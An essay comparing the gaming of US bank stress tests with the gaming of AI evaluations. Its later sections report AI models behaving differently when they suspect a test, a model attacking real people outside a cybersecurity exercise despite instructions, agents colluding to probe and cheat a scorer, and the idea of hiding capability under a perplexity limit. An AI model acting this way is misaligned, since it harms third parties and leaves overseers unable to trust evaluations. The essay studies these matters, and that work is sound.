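In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) argued that stagnation had already begun when the Fed froze the buffers in February. He also objected that the Fed had adopted several model changes that made the test milder while leaving out others that would have kept it realistic.

The freeze happened because the Fed consulted on every model at once, which shouldn't happen again. Later delays will depend on how long each consultation takes. The Fed already phased in material changes over two years, so correcting a flaw found in September 2027 would have had half its effect on results in June 2028 and its full effect in June 2029. With the new two-year average, the timing would be the same if the Fed could propose the corrected model, take comments and adopt it before the 2028 test. Otherwise, the correction would take a year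 longer.

The first consultation took 11 months, from October 2025 to September 2026, and missed the June test. Later consultations should cover much less. A year's delay is a drawback when a risk is growing quickly, but it is far shorter than the period for which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator left its coefficients unchanged.

### More varied scenarios

A bank that knows the models still has to guess the next scenario, but the Fed has made that easier too. Under a formula in its October 2025 proposal, share prices would fall by 50%, plus half of the previous year's rise or minus half of the previous year's fall, with the adjustment limited to ten points. A bank could expect a fall of 55% after a year in which shares rose by 10%, and 45% after a year in which they dropped by 10%. The 58% fall in the final 2026 scenario corresponds to a rise of about 16%. A bank buying a hedge therefore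 knows in advance that it should protect itself against a fall of at least 40%.

The proposed guides also have the ten-year Treasury yield fall by one to three percentage points. This makes a recession with falling interest rates the standard scenario, even though rising rates caused the trouble in 2023. The Fed could depart from the guides, but it would have to explain why. In its review of comments, the Fed accepts that its approach gives less attention to particular current risks in exchange for predictability.

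The 2026 market shock resembled the oil crisis of the 1970s, with high inflation and a sharp rise in Treasury yields, whereas yields fell in the main scenario. The shock applied only to trading positions at the banks with large trading books. A bond in one of those trading books therefore lost value, while an identical bond that the bank held as a long-term investment gained value.

Adding a second main scenario with rising interest rates, and counting the worse of the two results, would close much of that gap. It would also raise some banks' requirements unless the Fed softened the first scenario. The capital rules would still have to recognise losses on bonds. The Fed would now have to publish a draft of every extra scenario that affects requirements and take public comments on it. Barr already doubts that the Fed has enough staff to run the annual process with one scenario.

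### Scenarios that set no requirement

Supervisors can avoid some of these problems with exploratory scenarios, whose results don't determine any bank's capital requirement. While Barr was vice chair for supervision, the Fed used them to examine a recession with high inflation and the failure of large trading partners outside the banking system. Banks have much less reason to rearrange their balance sheets for these scenarios, and supervisors can pick a new subject each time.

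The Bank of England has extended the idea beyond banks. In June 2026 it began the scenario phase of its second system-wide exploratory scenario, on private markets, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE launches scenario phase of SWES on private markets* (2026). Private markets include company loans and ownership stakes that don't trade on public exchanges. More than 40 firms are taking part, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). In the scenario, share prices fall by 35%, the British economy shrinks by 4% and inflation rises to 7%, whereas inflation falls to 1% in the Fed's main 2026 scenario.

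Participants estimate their losses and then report, over two rounds, how they would respond. Suppose 20 investment funds each plan to raise £1 billion by selling the same type of loan. Each plan is reasonable if the others don't sell, but if they all sell, the price will fall. In a second round, the funds could learn of that problem and report what they would do next. The Fed's main test leaves out such knock-on effects, which Barr gives as a reason to make its models conservative.

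However, an exploratory scenario can't replace a capital requirement. A firm that expects no consequences may put little work into its answers, and supervisors may find a weakness and do nothing about it. The results are most useful if supervisors follow them up with individual firms. But the more burdensome that follow-up is for firms, the more reason they have to give reassuring answers.

### A harder date to predict

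When the Fed made its proposal, the rules required the market shock to use trading positions from a date between 1 October and 1 March. The proposal would widen that window to a year ending on 1 October, about two weeks before the Fed publishes the draft scenario. If the Fed kept the date secret until then, a bank that changed its positions for only a day, or even a quarter, could not be sure of a better result.

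A wider window discourages expensive temporary changes much more than cheap hedges. Suppose a bank can cut its projected loss by $3 billion by giving up trading positions that earn $100 million a month. This costs $100 million for one month but $1.2 billion for a full year, so the bank may decide to keep the positions. The share-price puts described earlier cost only $17 million a quarter. At steady prices, the bank could hold them all year for $68 million and still reduce its required capital by $3 billion. A second market shock is more likely than a wider window to catch these hedges.

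The wider window would apply to the market shock and the related default of a bank's largest trading partner. The rest of the test would start from a known date, 30 September, so a bank could still sell loans or securities just beforehand and buy them back in October.

### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr would rather remove most of the reward for gaming. In his September 2025 speech, where he cited Tarullo's 2024 paper, he proposed that the Fed keep running the test and publishing each bank's results but use a fixed rule, instead of those results, to set the buffer. He thinks 2.5% would probably suit most of the smaller tested banks. The largest banks with big trading operations would need more, and he suggests a requirement linked to the risks in their trading books.

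Barr argues that because the results would no longer set a binding requirement, the Fed would have no legal reason to publish its models and scenarios for comment. It could change them quickly and run several scenarios a year.

He concedes that requirements would become less sensitive to each bank's risks. Suppose two large banks each have $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and similar trading books, but one has riskier credit card loans. Under the test, the safer bank's buffer is 3.2% and the riskier bank's is 4.4%. A fixed rule that kept their total capital the same would set both buffers at 3.8%, so the safer bank would have to hold $6 billion more and the riskier one $6 billion less. Neither bank's buffer would rise if it then lent to riskier card customers, as long as the risk weights stayed the same.

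To make up for this, Barr would let the Fed set an individual requirement for a bank in exceptional cases, based on the test results and supervisors' judgment. He compares this to Pillar 2B, part of the British capital rules. If the Fed used a secret model to single out a bank, that bank might bring much the same complaint that the trade groups brought in 2024, though each dispute would involve only one bank.

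Banks could also game the fixed rule. Eight of them already cut their derivatives every December to lower their surcharge, and a trading-book requirement based on year-end figures would encourage the same behaviour. Separation would not make the test completely safe from gaming either. Some banks probably adjusted their models to suit the 2016 European test, even though it had no pass mark. That would be harder in the United States, where the Fed runs the models.

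Separating the capital requirement from the stress test would still have a clear advantage. At present, if banks learn to exploit the test, both the capital requirement and the main check on it become unreliable. Under Barr's plan, the fixed rule might be just as slow to change, but the Fed could use an independent, frequently updated test to see when the rule was out of date.

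## Do AI developers and AI systems fit themselves to known tests?

AI developers have fitted some models to known tests, so those models' scores overstate how well they handle new tasks. An AI model that recognises an evaluation may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. This has no equivalent in banking, because a mortgage is just as likely to default whether or not the Fed is examining it.

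Many AI evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and a high score is good advertising. Some scores also affect safety decisions. OpenAI, for example, tracks programming ability as part of its framework for managing the risks of new models.

A model's test score can be misleadingly high because the questions were in its training data, because the developer tested many versions and published only the best result, or because the developer trained the model on material that closely imitates the test.

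### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a developer may train a model on them without meaning to, which researchers call contamination.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and a model can solve 60% of tasks it has never seen. It saw 100 of the 500 during training and solves 95% of those. Its score is

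(100 × 95% + 400 × 60%) ÷ 500 = 67%.

A customer with new tasks of the same difficulty would still see only 60% of them solved.

The most direct way to check whether models are fitted to a known test is to write new questions that match the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models on GSM8k, a popular public set of school maths problems, and GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems written to the same standard. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the GSM8k problems, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

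A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports on public software projects. The model has to fix the bug, and hidden automated tests check the result. OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 rounds to find out what they had memorized about each task. Each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the task's wording for at least some tasks.

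Remembering the original fix helps a model most when the automated tests are unfair. Experienced programmers reviewed 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. A competent programmer would probably fail such a task, but a model that had seen the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned the later software release that introduced a feature missing from the task description.

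Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so memorisation could produce a gain that large. This doesn't show that memorisation caused the rise, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing names, and OpenAI does not give the share of tasks that each model remembered.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were also broken.

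SWE-bench Pro also allows a comparison of public and private tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built the private tasks from companies' own code, which AI developers are unlikely to have trained on. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. The gaps could be due to contamination, or to the companies' code being harder. GSM1k gave a cleaner comparison because its builders took care to match the difficulty of the two sets.

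### Many versions, one published score

A developer can also exploit a test without knowing any of its questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 ÷ [1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)].

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the votes.

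*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Some of that gain can be luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true score of 1,200, and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest measured score will average about 1,215 with ten versions and about 1,220 with 27. Singh and colleagues confirmed on the real site that a developer can gain from entering identical copies of a model.

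The simulated gain of 100 points is far too large to come from luck of that size alone, so it presumably also reflects differences between the versions. Choosing a version that users really prefer is ordinary product development. The published score is still misleading if a competitor had only one attempt, because readers can't tell how much of the lead came from a better model and how much from extra attempts. European banks have a similar opportunity when they choose a loan model for their stress test.

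### Training for the format

Developers can also train a model on examples that resemble the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from conversations on Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. To test the effect of this data, they trained versions of a model with and without it. On a set of questions similar to the Arena's, the win rate rose from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% with it.

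The higher win rate may reflect a real improvement. Arena questions come from real users, so a model trained on them may become more helpful to people who ask similar things. The gain is overfitting only to the extent that it disappears on other questions or tasks.

### Why reused tests held up better than expected

Researchers worried about repeated tests long before chatbots, and the first large studies were reassuring. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, examined a benchmark that had guided image-recognition research for most of a decade. The team collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested existing models on them.

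Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new one. If researchers had gradually overfitted the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new test's photographs were chosen. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

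*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. Scores on a separate part, which the organisers used only once, decided the winner. In most contests the two scores were close, even after many submissions.

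Statistics explains some of this. If researchers choose k models in advance and test them on n random questions, there is a 95% chance that no model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than

√[ln(40k) ÷ 2n].

The table gives the resulting limit in percentage points for a test with 50,000 questions (the size of the ImageNet set) and for one with 500 (the size of SWE-bench Verified).

| Models tested | 50,000 questions | 500 questions |
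|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 13.2 |

Testing a thousand times as many models barely increases the possible error, but using a hundredth of the questions makes it ten times as large. The formula doesn't cover researchers who use each score to design their next model, and in the worst case their errors can grow much faster. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found one reason this didn't happen with ImageNet. The models made many of the same mistakes, so testing more of them gave researchers fewer chances of a lucky score than the number of models suggests.

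These results apply only partly to today's language models. They suggest that repeated testing alone does limited harm when a test is large, but many current benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks. The studies also provide little evidence about contamination, because ImageNet researchers generally did not train on the test photographs.

The incentives differ as well. A Kaggle contestant who overfitted the visible scores would probably lose the prize, because the prize depended on data that nobody had seen. An AI developer that overfits a public benchmark can advertise the score immediately, and it faces no penalty if no one tests its model on fresh tasks.

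### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gave them tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Although the models roughly tied on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

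Each score is the share of requirements that a model's work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the first round, which Hong and colleagues described in October, the two companies' previous models both scored 65%. OpenAI's newer model therefore scored higher on the index but, if the two rounds were comparable, no higher on the work. Overfitting to benchmarks would produce that pattern.

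So would a difference in strengths, because an average can hide where a model does well. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the index for the earlier pair:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

An employer who needed programmers might prefer the model with the lower overall score, even if neither developer had trained for the test. Epoch's tasks also come from one organisation and include matters of taste. In the October round, for example, Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered graphic that didn't match Epoch's style.

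Another new test produced a different result. GDPx, a benchmark that the consultancy SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they thought it was poor at software engineering. If the model's scores on earlier benchmarks had come mainly from familiarity with those tests, it should have done worse on a new one.

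The 17-point gap shows that a benchmark index can predict performance on a particular job poorly. To establish overfitting, Epoch would need to compare each model's scores on public tasks with its scores on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. A model whose scores fell much more than its competitors' on the new tasks would probably be overfitted to the public ones.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

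So far, developers have adapted to the tests. A model can also adapt if it detects that it is probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 records of conversations from 61 datasets and asked how likely each was to come from a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on records of agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on a computer, than on ordinary chats.

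Identifying a test from a finished record is easier than noticing one while taking it. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, and count how often it mentions a test. But a model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Asking the model afterwards may reveal this, but the question may also suggest the idea.

A fourth method looks at the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, h, at each stage of its calculations. Researchers use examples to find weights, w, and a constant, b, such that

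w · h + b

is usually high for tests and low for ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.7 for all six models examined. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had earlier found a similar internal difference in one of Meta's models.

An internal difference doesn't prove that a model recognizes it is being tested. Tests often have a distinctive format, such as multiple-choice questions, and the calculation might detect only the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues against treating the abilities grouped under that name as one, so a model that scores high on one measure may not score high on another.

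Larger models seem to be better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in several model families, with detection improving roughly as a power law with size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out that they measure it differently. Their published percentages therefore can't be used to rank their models.

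### Does behaviour change when a model suspects a test?

At least some AI models behave better when they think they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. In o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became rarer if a model thought it was in a test and more common if it didn't. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

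Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the internal signs of test awareness in several models and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose in some models and fell in others, and the size of the change also varied.

This makes a good result harder to interpret than a bad one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research. That result would mean little if the models had behaved well because they recognised the evaluation, so the researchers also tested whether the models could tell it from real use.

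### The UK study of Claude Mythos 5

An incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, an unusual opportunity to study this question. In nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI says the most serious attempt caused no real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

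*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 attempted to complete such an attack in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose in 45% when researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't be confident the newer models behaved better because they were better aligned.

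A simple calculation shows how much awareness would be needed to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a newer model is no better than Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and so attacks in about 60% of those runs, but never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share a of all runs, its overall rate is

(1 − a) × 60%.

To bring the rate down to 1%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs, and to bring it down to 0.3%, in 99.5%. Awareness could be that common if models often recognise tests without writing so, but it would also have to prevent the behaviour every time. It seems more likely that the newer models also became somewhat better behaved. Their written reasoning supports this a little. When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles.

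Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are imaginary may see no harm in an attack. In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted to complete an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. In July, Mythos 5 attacked real people whom it had called simulated.

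Results can also depend on the form of the test. In simulated replays of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, suggesting or stating that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Questions alone would have given a much better impression of the model than its behaviour justified.

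### Agents that studied the scoring

A model may also adapt by trying to find out how a test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 took part, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the main aim was apparently to understand the automated scorer rather than to steal answers.

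Mistakes in the benchmark gave many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents cheat on tasks they can solve. But in the same month UK AISI also reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity abilities.

The agents adapted to what they believed about the scorer, even though the belief was apparently wrong. They had concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way, and they put a great deal of effort into getting round this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put it in place.

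## How much of an AI evaluation should be published?

For most AI evaluations, it is probably best to publish the method, a sample of the questions and any retired questions, while keeping the current ones from developers. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the current questions, so that organisation needs to be independent of the developer and free to report what it finds. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside assessors in late 2026 only partly meet these conditions.

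### Public, held-out, renewed and private tests

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, is fully public. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which AI companies largely stopped reporting them. Anyone can rerun the exam and check its questions, about 6.5% of which contain errors. But developers can also learn every answer, so a high score may reflect knowledge or memorized answers. The faulty questions partly help to tell these apart, because a model that often gives the official answer when it is wrong has probably seen the answer key.

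A tester can instead publish some tasks and hold out the rest, as the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro does. Developers can learn the format from the public tasks but can't memorise the private ones. Outsiders can rerun the public part but must take the rest on trust. If a model does worse on the private tasks, as GPT-5 did, outsiders can't tell whether it had memorised some public tasks or the private ones were harder. A tester could remove that doubt by writing all the tasks first and then choosing at random which to publish, so that the two sets are equally hard on average.

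The held-out set also has to be large enough to distinguish memorisation from chance. Suppose a model scores 67% on 500 public tasks and 60% on 500 held-out ones. Chance would typically move the difference by about 3 points (one standard deviation), so a gap of 7 points is fairly good evidence of memorisation. With only 100 held-out tasks, chance would move it by about 5 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. A held-out set of either size would fail to detect that a developer had trained its model on the format, because that raises both scores.

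Another option is to keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects new problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can count only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. These problems can be public because the model can't have memorised them in training. But scores from different periods are hard to compare. If one model solves 60% of the spring problems and its successor solves 66% of the autumn ones, the successor may be better or the autumn problems may have been easier. Running the older model on the autumn problems would help to show which, if its developer still offers it.

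The public learns least from a private test by an outside evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one at OpenAI. Six people from Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. The public will be able to read Apollo's conclusions and its account of the conditions it worked under, but probably won't be able to repeat the work. OpenAI may learn much more, since the work takes place on its premises.

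Secrecy is also harder for an AI evaluator than for the Fed, which runs its own models. The evaluator has to put its questions to the AI model, and if that model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record the questions.

### Where the comparison with banks holds and fails

| | US bank stress test | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes it | Large banks, because the rules require it | Usually any model the tester can get access to |
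| What it measures | Projected losses on holdings that banks report by category | Answers and actions in a set of tasks |
| How fast the subject can change | Years for most loans, days for some derivatives | Months, when a developer replaces the model |
| What depends on the result | The bank's capital requirement | Publicity, sales and the developer's own safety decisions |
| Who can check afterwards | The Fed, which holds the detailed data | Anyone with access to the model, which for unreleased models means the developer and the people it admits |

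Banks report their holdings in categories that the Fed defines, and the Fed can run a new scenario on the same data. No comparable form records what an AI model would do if it had a chance to deceive its developer, so testers have to put the model in invented situations and watch. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring this. When a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to game them. Cotra worries that plans for outsiders to "verify" and "audit" AI companies are advancing faster than the science.

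One theoretical argument for secrecy is weaker for AI evaluations than for bank stress tests. In Leitner and Williams's model, a secret test makes a bank rely on what it knows about its own assets, but an AI developer may not know how its model will behave in a new situation.

AI testers have a reason for secrecy that doesn't apply to banks. A published test may end up in an AI model's training data and change the model being tested, whereas a bank's existing cardholders don't become more likely to repay when its managers read the Fed's credit card model. Even a description of the method can affect behaviour. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 got their mistaken idea of the scoring from a published paper. Publishing the method of a mathematics test probably does little harm. But a tester who wants to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking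 may need to keep the scoring rules and the invented situations private too, at least until new ones replace them.

The date of a test matters for both banks and AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before its release, will miss problems that arise earlier. They could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, for example, because it happened much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally, often long before release. A test of the finished model is a little like a bank's balance sheet on 31 December, which may be accurate for that day but a poor guide to the rest of the year.

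Most AI evaluation results do not yet set a binding limit, which may be the biggest difference from bank stress tests. If AI companies or governments introduce such a limit, developers will have much more reason to game the evaluations.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

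Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one fragment at a time. If it gives the correct fragments in a test probabilities of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

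OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published the company's own figures, hoping they would help the industry agree on safety standards, although they also showed competitors how far OpenAI had got.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, a third OpenAI model with roughly the same loss,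 scores 149. Kaplan expects companies that could not improve pretraining to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Banks have the same incentive when a stress test sets their capital requirements. A bank can reduce its requirement by moving from risks the Fed's models cover to risks they leave out. Gandhi and Purnanandam found some signs that tested banks had done this. An AI company could respond to a perplexity limit in the same way without breaking any rule.

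*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) provides an estimate of how much progress the limit would miss. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading private models follow the same pattern, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because Ivanov's data come from a period when companies had no limit to work around. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives similar evidence from OpenAI, whose pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

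OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and has had no reason to make its models look worse than they were. A limit would give it a reason to do so. This is another case of Goodhart's law, but an AI company would game the test by making its models appear less capable, whereas a bank does it by appearing safer.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives a probability of zero to any fragment that contains the letter, yet it might be extremely capable. A subtler version would be harder to spot. If companies agreed not to go below a loss of 0.76, a company whose model had a loss of 0.70 could train it to give a probability of one in a million to one correct fragment in every 200. The loss would rise to about 0.77, and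 the model would appear to comply. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Even honest companies may report figures that can't be compared because, as Kaplan notes, each tests its models on its own code. They may also divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the file into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,200, they report losses per fragment of 0.90 and 0.75, and only the second model is over the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct this, but the companies would still be testing on different code. Banks in the European test use their own models, but they at least face the same scenario.

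Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared set of test data. That body would have to keep the data out of the companies' training, and either get access to the companies' models or give them the data.

They also worry that companies under a limit could keep discovering better training methods, and that capability might then jump when someone loosened or broke the limit. They would still support the proposal if an independent body judged compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare and the companies could improve the rules later.

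A limit based on several measures would be harder to game than one based on perplexity alone, much as a second market shock makes a narrow hedge less useful to a bank. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements but doesn't specify which. Companies could also publish several measures without attaching limits to them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Like Barr's plan to separate the stress test from capital requirements, publishing measures without limits gives companies less reason to distort the figures, but it wouldn't stop a company from going ahead.

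### Assessors inside the companies

The public can rely on these measures only if someone outside the company checks them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company admit a team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

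Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings. But an evaluator with no formal power can still find things a company hasn't published.

In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, along with company computers and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what the evaluators see could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

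METR published its first results under this kind of access in November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. When they included other developers' models, the result of one of their main calculations dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Even with access to internal data, they could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', so they could not entirely separate capability from familiarity with the tests.

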